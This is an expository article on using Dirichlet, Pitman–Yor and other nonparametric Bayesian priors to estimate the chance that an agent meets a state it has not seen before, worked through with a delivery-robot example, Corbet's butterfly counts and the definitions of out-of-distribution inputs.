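# Estimating the chance of an unseen state with nonparametric Bayesian priors, and using it to flag unfamiliar inputs to agents

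## The problem of the state not yet seen

The problem is to estimate, from the observations made so far, how likely the next one is to be of a kind not seen before. Statisticians call this the problem of unseen species because ecologists were among the first to need an answer. The same problem arises for an agent, a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays a video game. Statistical tools called nonparametric Bayesian priors can give this probability because they set no limit in advance on how many kinds there are.

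In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the computer scientist Benjamin Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and one day finds a vase there. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that agents should recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. He notes that researchers have studied this kind of recognition widely for image classifiers but much less for agents.

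### A robot and its record

Suppose, for example, that a robot carries parcels around an office building. Its software turns each moment's camera and sensor readings into a label, such as "corridor, door open, nobody about" or "lift lobby, crowded". Each label defines a state, so two moments with the same label count as the same state, even if they look different to a person. The record lists the states in the order the robot met them. After some weeks it holds 1,000 visits to 50 distinct states. The robot visited 11 of these states exactly once and the other 39 an average of about 25 times each.

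The estimated chance of an unseen state depends on how states are labelled. If every arrangement of pixels had its own label, nearly every moment would be new, whereas if the only labels were "moving" and "stopped", nothing would be new after the first minute. Labelling errors also distort the estimate, because each one can be recorded as a state visited once, and the number of such states provides much of the information about what is missing. Ecologists share this concern, and *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* describes a method by Willis that estimates the number of species seen once instead of trusting the raw count.

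### Learning from a record whose order does not matter

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Suppose the robot's owner thinks the lift lobby is crowded on either a tenth or half of visits, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of a crowd on the first visit is then 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. If the robot finds a crowd on that visit, the probability that the lobby is crowded on half of visits rises from 1/2 to 5/6, because a crowd is five times as likely under that hypothesis as under the other. The chance of a crowd on the next visit therefore rises to about 0.43.

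The order of the visits does not affect the posterior. Two crowded visits followed by an empty one give the same result as an empty visit followed by two crowded ones. A sequence is exchangeable when reordering it does not change its joint probability.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability has a surprisingly concrete meaning. Someone whose probabilities for an endless sequence are exchangeable must assign exactly the probabilities of a person who believes that there is one fixed distribution over states, that each state is an independent draw from it, and who is merely unsure which distribution it is. For $t$ possible states, where state $j$ occurs $n_j$ times in a given sequence, the probability of that sequence is

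$$P = \int p_1^{n_1} p_2^{n_2} \cdots p_t^{n_t} \, d\mu(p),$$

where $p$ runs over the candidate distributions and $\mu$, the weight on each candidate, is the prior. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, finds the result remarkable because it begins with a purely subjective judgement about order and ends with a person who ought to act as if objective chances were at work.

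Exchangeability is not obviously a sensible assumption for a robot, because the order of its states matters. A robot reaches the lobby from the corridor, and a shuffled log would show it jumping between floors. A weaker assumption is partial exchangeability, under which the probability of a sequence depends only on its starting state and on how often each transition between states occurs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further and suggests that a rational prior may have no interesting symmetries unless we suppose that no deterministic law governs the sequence. Exchangeability is still the place to start, because it makes the mathematics of new states simplest.

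### The trouble with a fixed list

The classical way to predict from a record is Laplace's rule of succession. In its simplest form, if an event has occurred $n$ times in $N$ trials, the probability that it occurs next time is $(n+1)/(N+2)$. For $t$ possible outcomes, of which outcome $j$ has occurred $n_j$ times, the probability of seeing outcome $j$ next is

$$\frac{n_j + 1}{N + t}.$$

The rule follows from a prior that treats all distributions over the $t$ outcomes as equally likely.

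With the robot's 50 states as the list, this formula gives a state with a single visit a probability of 2/1,050, or about 0.19%. The probabilities of all 50 states sum to (1,000 + 50)/1,050, which is exactly 1, so a fifty-first state has probability zero. More data will not change this, because Bayes' theorem only redistributes belief among the hypotheses in the prior, and under every hypothesis in this prior the 50 states have a total probability of 1.

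Padding the list with blank entries gives unseen states some probability, but the amount depends on how many blanks someone chooses to add. For the same record, ten blanks would receive 1/1,060 each, making the chance of something new about 0.94%, while a hundred blanks would make it 8.7%. The list cannot be infinite either. As the mathematician S. L. Zabell points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, no prior can treat infinitely many categories alike, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

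The difficulty is about as old as Bayes' theorem. In his appendix to Bayes' essay, Richard Price imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of sides, and observed that the first throw shows only that the solid has the side that came up. In the nineteenth century, the logician Augustus De Morgan argued that after drawing $t$ sorts we should "allow ourselves to imagine there may be sorts not yet come out". He proposed an extra category for them, but without a clear justification.

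According to Zabell, the problem seems paradoxical because we have no earlier belief to revise about an unsuspected event, unlike one we have considered and judged impossible. He resolves this by assigning probabilities to the pattern of repetitions instead of to the names of the states. The next state may match the first one observed, or the second, or none of them. A person can hold opinions about that pattern without any idea what the unseen states are. The Dirichlet process, a prior that always reserves some probability for unseen states, is the standard way to make such opinions precise.

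### Corbet's butterflies

The problem became famous through the work of the British naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, as *Generalized Empirical Bayes Modeling via Frequentist Goodness of Fit* recounts. *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943) reports his tally of 620 species, of which 118 were represented by a single specimen, 74 by two and 44 by three. The counts for the most common species are incomplete because Corbet stopped taking every butterfly he saw once he had 24 of a species.

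Ronald Fisher, the statistician among the three, remarked that a collection by itself gives no indication of how many species are missing from it. Estimating that number requires an assumption. Fisher assumed that abundances vary enormously and follow a smooth curve, with a great many species so rare that a collector will probably miss them. This gives the formula $\alpha x^n / n$ for the expected number of species with $n$ specimens, where $\alpha$ measures the richness of the fauna and $x$ is a number just below 1 that depends on the sample size. The fitted curve predicted 135 species with one specimen, and Corbet had 118. Over the whole range from 1 to 24 specimens, the differences between the curve and the counts were well within what chance would produce.

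In the usual telling, Corbet also wanted to know how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. Alternately adding and subtracting his counts for the species he had already caught (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) gives an estimate of 75 new species.

But the number holds only if the next two years resemble the last two. Corbet warned that in temperate climates, results from one part of the year usually do not apply to other seasons or to the year as a whole. C. B. Williams, who ran a light-trap for moths in England, found that the richness $\alpha$ of his catch rose and fell regularly with the season.

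### Three questions about the robot

The butterfly collector's worry about seasons differs from the worry about rare species, and for an agent it is useful to separate three questions.

1. How likely is the next state to be new? The answer is a forecast, which the robot can make before it looks. The Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of states visited once by the number of visits, puts it at 11/1,000, or 1.1%.
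2. Is this input new? Here the input has already arrived. If the software has given it a label, a glance at the record settles the matter. The hard part comes earlier, since no two camera images are identical and something must decide how unusual an image has to be before it deserves a label of its own.
3. Has the distribution changed? This concerns the process that generates the inputs, and a single input will rarely settle it.

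Suppose a pipe bursts and the robot meets a flooded corridor for the first time. The input is certainly new, but the forecast of 1.1% was not wrong, because at that rate roughly one visit in 90 should bring something new. The robot can also meet a familiar state when the forecast is high. On its first morning it should expect a new state on almost every visit, but its second visit may be to the corridor it has just left.

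An agent can meet a new state even when the distribution of states has not changed. Suppose window cleaners have come to the third floor twice a year since long before the robot arrived. When the robot first sees them, it has no record of that state, but the state comes from the same distribution as the ones it has recorded. Plaut similarly argues that distribution shift did not cause a fault that was already present in the training environment and went unnoticed because it was rare.

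Now suppose the firm starts making its deliveries at night. "Corridor, lights off" used to account for one visit in 1,000 and now accounts for one in five. Every label is familiar, so a check for new states finds nothing. The estimated chance of a new state even falls, although the robot's circumstances have changed greatly. After another 1,000 visits without a new state, at most 11 states in the record of 2,000 visits have been visited only once, so the Good–Turing estimate has at least halved, to 0.55% or less.

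Plaut discusses a real example of this from CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still clearing gaps and avoiding enemies. Everything in the scene was familiar except the coin's position. The state would be new if its label included the coin's distance from the wall, but not if the label were only "coin ahead". Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better in this game than asking for help at random. Plaut guesses that a small yellow object in a different spot is a subtler change than those methods normally have to detect.

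States can also disappear, and a record of past observations is poor evidence that they have. *The Butterflies of Barro Colorado Island, Panama* lists 601 species for the island between 1923 and 2013, of which collectors found only 373 from 1993 onwards. A statistical estimate for the recent period was at least 514 species. Many of the missing species were therefore probably still there but uncaught, while others may have died out, and a list of catches doesn't show which are which.

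### What "out-of-distribution" means

Writers on machine learning call an input out-of-distribution when it does not belong with the training data, but they disagree about what "belong" means. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) defines the term by where the input came from. The learner trains only on samples from a distribution $D_{in}$. Each later input comes from a second distribution, $D_{out}$, with some probability $\alpha$ (unrelated to Fisher's) and otherwise from $D_{in}$. An input is out-of-distribution if it came from $D_{out}$. If the two distributions overlap, the same input could have come from either.

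Other papers define "out-of-distribution" by what the inputs contain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), out-of-distribution inputs belong to classes that don't overlap with the training classes. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers require new classes, while others also count changes of style or context within the old ones. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls it semantic shift when the labels change and covariate shift when only the appearance of the inputs does. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) probably uses the term most broadly, since it includes even a rare traffic sign that appears in a few training images but that the model may not have learned.

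The definition by origin suits the robot best because it distinguishes inputs that are new from inputs generated by a changed process. From here on, an input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different process than the one that produced the training record, and distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the agent's inputs. The rare traffic sign and the window cleaners are therefore in-distribution, however badly the model handles the sign. The dark corridors of the night shift are out-of-distribution, even though the robot has seen one before.

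Shift also comes in degrees. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures the worst case. It considers every event that has at least a chosen probability under the new distribution, and takes the smallest ratio of an event's training probability to its new probability. A state that goes from 0.1% of visits to 20% has a ratio of 1/200. A state that is common under the new distribution but that the old process could never have produced has a ratio of zero. A new-state forecast is relevant at most to the second case, and the first can be just as dangerous if the robot handles dark corridors badly.

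### A forecast on the assumption of no shift

By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who adopts an exchangeable prior reasons as if one fixed distribution produced every state, past and future. The hypotheses in the prior differ only about which distribution that is, and none of them has the distribution changing partway through. So no record, however strange, can lead to a posterior that gives any probability to a shift. Laplace's rule had a similar defect, since no record could lead it to give any probability to a state off the list. The Dirichlet process fixes that defect by allowing for unlisted states, but it still gives no probability to a change in the distribution.

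The 1.1% is thus a forecast of how often new states will appear if nothing changes. It may still be useful as a baseline for noticing a change. If each visit independently had a 1.1% chance of bringing a new state, the probability of three or more new states in the next 20 visits would be about 0.13%. An owner who saw that happen would have good reason to suspect that the building had changed since the robot learned it. That suspicion would come from the owner doubting the model's main assumption, not from the model itself. It could also be wrong, because a robot that enters a side wing for the first time will meet several new states in a row even if the building hasn't changed.

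## How a prior yields the chance of a new state

Laplace's rule works as if the robot had paid one imaginary visit to every state on the list before the record began. Adding a hundred blank entries to the list therefore adds a hundred imaginary visits, which is why padding the list changes the forecast so much. One remedy is to fix the total number of imaginary visits and divide it equally among the states, however long the list is.

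Call this total $\theta$ and the length of the list $K$. Each state starts with $\theta/K$ imaginary visits. After $n$ real visits, $n_i$ of them to state $i$, the probability that state $i$ comes next is

$$\frac{n_i + \theta/K}{n + \theta}.$$

If the robot has met $k$ of the $K$ states, the others have a combined probability of $(1 - k/K)\,\theta/(n+\theta)$. For the robot's record of 1,000 visits to 50 states, with $\theta = 10.9$ (a value that comes from the record, as explained below), this is 1.0% for a list of 1,000 states and 1.1% for a list of a million. Lengthening the list further makes almost no difference, because the combined probability approaches $\theta/(n+\theta)$ even as the probability of each unseen state approaches zero. Teh's *Dirichlet Process* describes the Dirichlet process as the limit of this kind of construction as $K$ goes to infinity.

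### A prior over distributions

*A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (Ferguson, 1973) introduced the Dirichlet process, which needs no list of possible states. Its definition builds on the Dirichlet distribution, a prior over proportions $p_1, \dots, p_r$ that add up to 1. The density is proportional to $p_1^{a_1-1} \cdots p_r^{a_r-1}$, where each $a_i$ acts as a number of imaginary visits. A record with $n_i$ visits to category $i$ multiplies this density by $p_1^{n_1} \cdots p_r^{n_r}$, so the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with $a_i + n_i$ in place of $a_i$. Under the prior, the expected value of $p_i$ is $a_i$ divided by the sum of all the $a$'s.

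A Dirichlet process has two ingredients, the concentration $\theta$ and a base distribution $H$, which supplies the labels of new states. Let $G$ be the unknown distribution that generates the robot's states. Now divide all possible states into finitely many groups $A_1, \dots, A_r$. $G$ has a Dirichlet process prior if, for every such division,

$$(G(A_1), \dots, G(A_r)) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\theta H(A_1), \dots, \theta H(A_r)).$$

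Suppose $H$ gives a probability of 0.3 to the group $A$ of all crowded states. Before any data, the expected share of crowded states under $G$ is also 0.3. According to Teh, the variance of that share is $H(A)(1-H(A))/(\theta+1)$, so the standard deviation is about 0.13 when $\theta$ is 10.9 and about 0.05 when $\theta$ is 100. A large $\theta$ therefore keeps $G$ close to $H$. It also makes new states more common, since new states are drawn from $H$.

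The definition has to hold for every division into groups at once, and it isn't obvious that any random distribution can manage this. The stick-breaking construction shows that one can, by building it. Start with a stick of length 1, which stands for the total probability. Break off a random fraction $\beta_1$ and make its length the probability of a first state, with a label drawn from $H$. Then break a fraction $\beta_2$ off what remains for a second state, and so on forever. The probability of the $j$th state is

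$$\pi_j = \beta_j \prod_{l=1}^{j-1} (1 - \beta_l).$$

Each fraction is an independent draw from the Beta$(1,\theta)$ distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has mean $1/(1+\theta)$. With $\theta = 10.9$, each break takes an average of 8.4% of the remaining stick, and after 50 breaks about 1.2% of the stick is left on average. Some of the stick always remains, so there are always more states to come. States recur because the construction puts all the probability in separate lumps, one for each state, even when $H$ is smooth.

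### The predictive rule

The chance of a new state now follows in a few lines. Take any group of states $A$ and let $n_A$ be the number of recorded visits that fall in it. Dividing all states into $A$ and everything else gives a Dirichlet distribution with two categories. Updating it as above gives

$$P(\text{next state in } A \mid \text{record}) = E[G(A) \mid \text{record}] = \frac{\theta H(A) + n_A}{\theta + n}.$$

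We assume that $H$ is smooth, meaning that no single label has positive probability under it. There are then two cases to work out.

- If $A$ contains only state $i$, which the robot has visited $n_i$ times, then $H(A) = 0$ and the probability is $n_i/(n+\theta)$.
- If $A$ contains every label missing from the record, then $H(A) = 1$ and $n_A = 0$, so the probability is $\theta/(n+\theta)$.

A state the robot has visited once has about a 0.1% chance of coming next, and a state it has visited 25 times has about a 2.5% chance. The chance of a new state is 10.9/1,010.9, or about 1.1%. This 1.1% is an average over all possible $G$. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet, 2022) gives the full posterior of the missing mass, which for a Dirichlet process is a Beta$(\theta, n)$ distribution. For the robot, its standard deviation is about a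 third of a percentage point if we take $\theta$ as known.

The assumption that $H$ is smooth affects the estimate in practice. Suppose the robot's software can produce only 200 different labels and $H$ gives each the same probability. A quarter of draws from $H$ will then repeat a label already in the record, so the chance of a new state falls from 1.1% to 0.8%.

The rule has the property of exchangeability that a Bayesian model of this kind needs. Take the sequence corridor, lobby, corridor. The first visit is bound to be new, the second is new with probability $\theta/(1+\theta)$, and the third repeats the corridor with probability $1/(2+\theta)$. For the sequence corridor, corridor, lobby, the same numerators appear in a different order over the same denominators, so the product is the same. In general, the probability of a particular pattern of repetitions is

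$$\frac{\theta^k}{\theta(\theta+1)\cdots(\theta+n-1)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} (n_i - 1)!.$$

Every new state contributes a factor of $\theta$, and the later visits to state $i$ contribute $1, 2, \dots, n_i - 1$.

Two pictures of this rule are common. In the first, an urn starts with one black ball of weight $\theta$. At each step, someone draws a ball with probability proportional to its weight. If it is coloured, they return it with a new ball of the same colour, with weight 1. If it is black, they return it with a ball of a new colour, also of weight 1. The second picture is the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to $\theta$. Colours and tables both stand for states. In both pictures,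 states that have appeared more often are more likely to appear next.

### Adding a discount

The record affects the chance $\theta/(n+\theta)$ only through its length. Suppose a second robot, with the same $\theta$ of 10.9, has also made 1,000 visits but has met 500 distinct states. Its forecast is the same 1.1%, even though it found a new state on half of its visits. De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015), in *Are Gibbs–type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, regard this as too restrictive. They argue that the forecast should depend at least on the number of distinct states, because that number summarises how varied the record is.

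The Pitman–Yor process provides this dependence through a second parameter, the discount $\sigma$, which lies between 0 and 1 (and may equal 0). Under it,

$$P(\text{new state}) = \frac{\theta + \sigma k}{\theta + n}, \qquad P(\text{state } i) = \frac{n_i - \sigma}{\theta + n}.$$

The concentration $\theta$ can be negative here, as long as it is greater than $-\sigma$. Setting $\sigma = 0$ gives the Dirichlet process.

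The urn needs only a small change, which Balocchi and colleagues take from Zabell. When someone draws the black ball, the new colour enters with weight $1-\sigma$ instead of 1, and the remaining $\sigma$ goes to black. Each discovery therefore makes further discoveries a little more likely than they would otherwise be. The change also puts newly found states at a disadvantage. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a state with 25 visits is 49 times as likely to come next as a state with one visit, compared with 25 times under the Dirichlet process.

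For the robot's record, $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ give $(1 + 25)/1{,}001$, or about 2.6%, more than twice the forecast from the Dirichlet process. The second robot, with 500 states, would get 25%.

### How fast new states accumulate

The two processes differ more as the record grows. Under the Dirichlet process, the chance that visit $i+1$ brings a new state is $\theta/(\theta+i)$. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of distinct states after $n$ visits, which Teh approximates as $\theta \ln(1 + n/\theta)$. This number grows logarithmically, so once the record is long, every tenfold increase in its length adds about $2.3\,\theta$ states. Under a Pitman–Yor process with $\sigma$ above 0, the number of distinct states grows in proportion to $n^\sigma$, a power law.

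The table continues the robot's record of 1,000 visits and 50 states under both processes, with $\theta = 10.9$ for the Dirichlet process and $\theta = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ for the Pitman–Yor process.

| Total visits | Expected distinct states, Dirichlet | Chance of a new state, Dirichlet | Expected distinct states, Pitman–Yor | Chance of a new state, Pitman–Yor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.1% | 50 | 2.6% |
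| 2,000 | 58 | 0.54% | 72 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 75 | 0.11% | 162 | 0.82% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 518 | 0.26% |

An owner who cannot choose between these two settings could count the new states in the next 1,000 visits. The count should be seven or eight under one setting and about 22 under the other.

Stick-breaking helps explain the difference. In a Pitman–Yor process, the $j$th break takes a random fraction of the remaining stick, with distribution Beta$(1-\sigma, \theta + j\sigma)$, so later breaks tend to take smaller fractions. With $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the first break takes 25% of the stick on average, and the fiftieth takes about 2% of what is left. Rare states therefore hold much more of the probability than they do under a Dirichlet process. Balocchi and colleagues note that the probability of the $j$th most common state falls off like $j^{-1/\sigma}$, or $1/j^2$ when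 $\sigma = 0.5$. Under the Dirichlet process it falls geometrically, which is much faster.

The discount also makes the prior less committed to a particular number of states. De Blasi and colleagues tested this on 50 data points from two well-separated bell curves, using models that had to infer the number of groups. They set each prior to expect 25 groups. With a Dirichlet process, the posterior probability of two groups was only 0.1%, and the most probable number was nine. With a Pitman–Yor process with $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.73$, the probability of two groups was 46%. The Dirichlet process did worse because its prior for the number of groups was sharply peaked around the wrong value. This was a toy example with a deliberately bad guess, and the robot's states, unlike these data points, already have labels. But it suggests that a badly chosen $\theta$ can do lasting harm, so it is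 worth asking how to learn $\theta$ from the record.

### Learning the concentration

The usual method is to choose the value of $\theta$ that makes the record most probable. In the formula for the probability of a pattern, the factorials don't involve $\theta$, so only $n$ and $k$ matter. Taking the logarithm of the rest and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{k}{\theta} = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{\theta + i}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\theta}{\theta + i}.$$

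The right-hand side of the second equation is the expected number of distinct states, so the maximum-likelihood value of $\theta$ is the one that makes this expected number equal the number of states the robot has met. For 1,000 visits, the expected number is 27 if $\theta = 5$ and 79 if $\theta = 20$. The robot met 50, and solving the equation numerically gives $\theta \approx 10.9$, which produces the 1.1% forecast.

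Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because it estimates a parameter of the prior from the data. The forecast then depends on the number of distinct states again, since a robot that had seen more of them would have a larger estimate of $\theta$. The complaint about the robot with 500 states therefore applies only when someone fixes $\theta$ in advance.

The estimate is also fairly uncertain. With $\theta = 10.9$, the number of distinct states in 1,000 visits has a standard deviation of about 6, by Teh's formula for its variance. The robot could easily have met 44 states or 56, which would have given estimates of 9.3 or 12.7 for $\theta$ and forecasts of 0.9% or 1.3%.

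Another option is to put a prior on $\theta$ and average over it. Suppose the owner thinks $\theta$ is equally likely to be 5 or 20. The record of 50 states is about 5.4 times as probable under $\theta = 20$, so the averaged chance of a new state is about 1.7%. Each distinct state multiplies the odds in favour of 20 by four, the ratio of the two values. If the robot had met 45 states in the same number of visits, the odds would have strongly favoured $\theta = 5$ and the forecast would have been about 0.5%. As De Blasi and colleagues point out, a Dirichlet process with a prior on $\theta$ is no longer a Dirichlet process, because its new-state probability depends on $k$. The example is extreme because it allows only two values, and a smoother prior on $\theta$ would make the forecast change more gradually.

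### A shortcut and its error

The equation for $\theta$ has no exact solution in simple terms, which makes a shortcut tempting. Mobin, Arnemann and Sommer, in *Information-based learning by agents in unbounded state spaces*, describe an exploring agent that updates $\theta$ after every observation with the formula

$$\theta \approx \frac{k}{\ln n + 0.577 + \frac{1}{2n} - \frac{1}{12n^2}}.$$

For the robot's record this gives $\theta \approx 6.7$ and a new-state probability of about 0.7%, well below the 1.1% from the exact equation.

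The gap comes from the denominator, which approximates the harmonic sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$. The exact equation uses $1/\theta + 1/(\theta+1) + \dots + 1/(\theta+n-1)$, which equals the harmonic sum only when $\theta = 1$. When $\theta$ is 10.9, the exact sum starts at about 1/11, so it lacks the harmonic sum's large early terms and comes to about 4.6 instead of about 7.5. The shortcut therefore divides by too large a number and makes $\theta$ too small. When the true solution is below 1, it makes $\theta$ too large.

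A longer record reduces the error, but very slowly. If the number of states grew exactly as expected under a Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$, the shortcut would still underestimate $\theta$ by about 20% after a million visits.

The error probably mattered less for the agent than it would for the robot. Mobin and colleagues gave the agent a separate process for each pair of state and action, so each process had a much shorter record. If an action has led to 4 distinct states in 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a 5.3% chance that the next attempt leads to a new state, and the exact equation gives 5.7%.

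The shortcut may even be safer when all 20 attempts have led to the same state. The exact maximum-likelihood estimate is then $\theta = 0$, which gives a new outcome zero probability, the problem the Dirichlet process was meant to solve. The shortcut gives 1.4%. The example shows that a maximum-likelihood estimate can be badly overconfident when the record is short. A prior on $\theta$ that rules out zero would be a more principled way to avoid the zero probability.

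### Learning the discount

A Pitman–Yor process has two parameters to learn, and the states seen only once are a good guide to one of them, the discount $\sigma$. Balocchi and colleagues report that, when $\sigma$ is above 0, the proportion of distinct states with exactly one visit approaches $\sigma$ as the record grows. In the robot's record, this proportion is 11 out of 50, or 0.22. The forecast of 2.6% assumes a discount of 0.5, which doesn't fit the record well because we would then expect roughly 25 such states.

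A Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$ fits much better. It predicts about 10.8 states with a single visit, and the robot has 11. For a long record, the expected number of states with $r$ visits is about $\theta/r$. Fisher's formula for butterflies gives the same result when $x$ is close to 1 and $\alpha$ equals $\theta$.

With $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.22$, the Pitman–Yor rule gives $0.22 \times 50/1{,}000 = 1.1\%$, the same as the Good–Turing estimate. Balocchi and colleagues describe the Pitman–Yor estimate as a smoothed version of Good–Turing when the record is long. It replaces the observed number of states seen once with the number expected from $\sigma$ and $k$.

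Balocchi and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma$ converges to the right value if the probabilities of rare states follow a power law closely enough, though the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. But no amount of data will determine $\theta$, even if the Pitman–Yor model is exactly right, because the number of distinct states divided by $n^\sigma$ converges to a random limit, and $\theta$ affects only the distribution of that limit. A single record, however long, provides only one draw from that distribution, so the posterior for $\theta$ will continue to depend heavily on the prior.

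The forecast depends less on $\theta$ as more distinct states are discovered. The numerator of the Pitman–Yor rule is $\theta + \sigma k$, and with thousands of distinct states, $\sigma k$ will usually be much larger than $\theta$. With the robot's 50 states, $\theta$ still makes some difference. Raising it from 1 to 5 while keeping $\sigma$ at 0.5 increases the forecast from 2.6% to 3.0%.

The discount can clearly improve the fit to real data. De Blasi and colleagues apply the Pitman–Yor process to gene fragments from *Naegleria gruberi*, a single-celled organism. A sample of 969 fragments from cells grown without oxygen contained 631 distinct genes, and 491 of these appeared only once. With the fitted values $\sigma = 0.66$ and $\theta = 155.5$, the chance that the next fragment comes from a new gene is 50.9%, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 50.7%. The best-fitting Dirichlet process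 has $\theta \approx 783$ and gives only 44.7%. It also fits the counts poorly, predicting about 433 genes seen once and 120 seen twice, when the actual numbers were 491 and 72.

### Gibbs-type priors

The Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes both belong to a wider family, the Gibbs-type priors. A prior of this type gives a pattern of repetitions the probability

$$V_{n,k} \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-\sigma)(2-\sigma)\cdots(n_i - 1 - \sigma),$$

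where $\sigma$ is less than 1, the product for a state with one visit is 1, and the weights $V_{n,k}$ depend only on the number of visits and the number of distinct states. The weights must also satisfy $V_{n,k} = (n - \sigma k)V_{n+1,k} + V_{n+1,k+1}$, which ensures that the probabilities of all the possible next states add up to 1. The chance of a new state is $V_{n+1,k+1}/V_{n,k}$.

Prediction therefore works in two steps, as De Blasi and colleagues explain. The first divides the probability between new states and old ones, using only $n$ and $k$. The second divides the old states' share among them in proportion to $n_i - \sigma$.

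The discount can be negative in this family, which suits an environment with a finite number of states because each discovery then makes further discoveries less likely. With $\sigma = -1$ and $\theta$ equal to a whole number $t$, the Pitman–Yor rule gives new states a probability of $(t-k)/(t+n)$. This is Laplace's rule for a list of $t$ states, and with $t = 60$ it gives the same 0.94% as the robot's list with ten blanks. Every Gibbs-type prior with a negative $\sigma$ amounts to a Pitman–Yor process of this kind with a prior on the length of the list. De Blasi and colleagues recommend negative values when the number of species is limited, as is common in ecology, and values of zero or more when the number of species is very large and the sample has probably revealed only a small fraction of them.

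One example, due to Gnedin, has a list that is certain to be finite but whose expected length is infinite. With $\sigma = -1$, its weights give a new-state probability of

$$\frac{k(k-\gamma)}{n(n+\gamma)},$$

where $\gamma$ is a parameter between 0 and 1. For the robot with $\gamma = 0.5$, this is about 0.25%, less than a quarter of the forecast from the Dirichlet process. The record suggests that this is too low. With $\sigma = -1$, a record of 1,000 visits to 50 states should contain only two or three states with a single visit, and the robot's has 11.

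Unlike the Good–Turing estimator, a Gibbs-type prior with fixed parameters cannot use that last fact, because its forecast depends only on $n$ and $k$. Priors outside the family can give forecasts that depend on all the counts, and putting a prior on $\sigma$ is one way to get such a prior. De Blasi and colleagues consider this dependence the most desirable in principle, but they note that the mathematics becomes much harder and that it is unclear how the forecast should depend on each count.

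## Why these rules rather than others

The priors considered so far use the same record but give the robot forecasts ranging from 0.25% to 2.6%. Some fit the record better than others, but a good fit doesn't explain why anyone is justified in assigning a probability to a state they can't yet describe. Zabell starts from the pattern of repetitions, which a person can have opinions about before any states have appeared.

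### Beliefs about repetitions

If we number the robot's visits and group those to the same state, the record "corridor, lobby, corridor" gives the groups {1, 3} and {2}. These groups form a partition of the visits, which does not include the states' names.

A random partition is exchangeable if any two partitions with the same group sizes have the same probability. For three visits, the partition {1, 3} and {2} must be as probable as the partition {1, 2} and {3}. The probability therefore depends only on how many states appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. Zabell calls these numbers the frequencies of the frequencies.

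In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, the economist Burkhard Schipper (2022) shows how to recover a person's beliefs about the chance of a new state from the bets they would accept. A risk-neutral person who puts that chance at 1.1% should pay up to about $11 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the next state is new. Nobody needs to describe the state in advance to settle the bet.

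Schipper thinks exchangeability is reasonable when each observation comes about in a similar way. He concedes that this depends on perspective. An inventor will regard each discovery as unique, while an agency that funds hundreds of laboratories may treat their discoveries as alike.

### Kingman's theorem

J. F. C. Kingman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for partitions. He showed that every exchangeable random partition of an infinite sequence is an average of what he called paintbox processes. Each paintbox process is defined by a list of probabilities in descending order, $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$, that add up to at most 1, with the remainder written $p_0$. On each visit, the robot finds itself in the $j$th most common state with probability $p_j$, and with probability $p_0$ it meets a state that will never occur again. The average is weighted by a prior over the lists.

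An owner with exchangeable beliefs therefore reasons as if some fixed list existed and only its contents were uncertain. The owner can believe that the most common state probably accounts for a fifth of visits with no idea which state that is.

Kingman was puzzled at first that lists adding up to exactly 1 did not produce every exchangeable partition. The leftover $p_0$ is needed because a state can appear once and never again, while any state that repeats must recur infinitely often. For the robot, $p_0$ could represent corrupted labels that never repeat. The Dirichlet process sets $p_0$ to zero, so under that prior the robot would eventually return to all 11 of the states it has visited once.

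Kingman's theorem allows owners with exchangeable beliefs to make different forecasts from the same data. One owner may be certain that there are exactly 50 states, and another that 1% of visits will always bring a state that never recurs. After the same 1,000 visits, in which all 50 states the first owner expects have appeared and no others, the first owner gives a new state no chance and the second gives it at least a 1% chance.

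### De Morgan's rule

Zabell gets a definite forecast by using a prior that Kingman derived from the limit behind the Dirichlet process, in which a growing number of states share a fixed total of $\theta$ imaginary visits. The probability of any particular state goes to zero, but the probability of the most common state, whichever it is, converges to a proper distribution, as do the probabilities of the second most common state and the rest. The resulting prior over Kingman's lists is the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, which gives a new state the familiar probability $\theta/(n+\theta)$.

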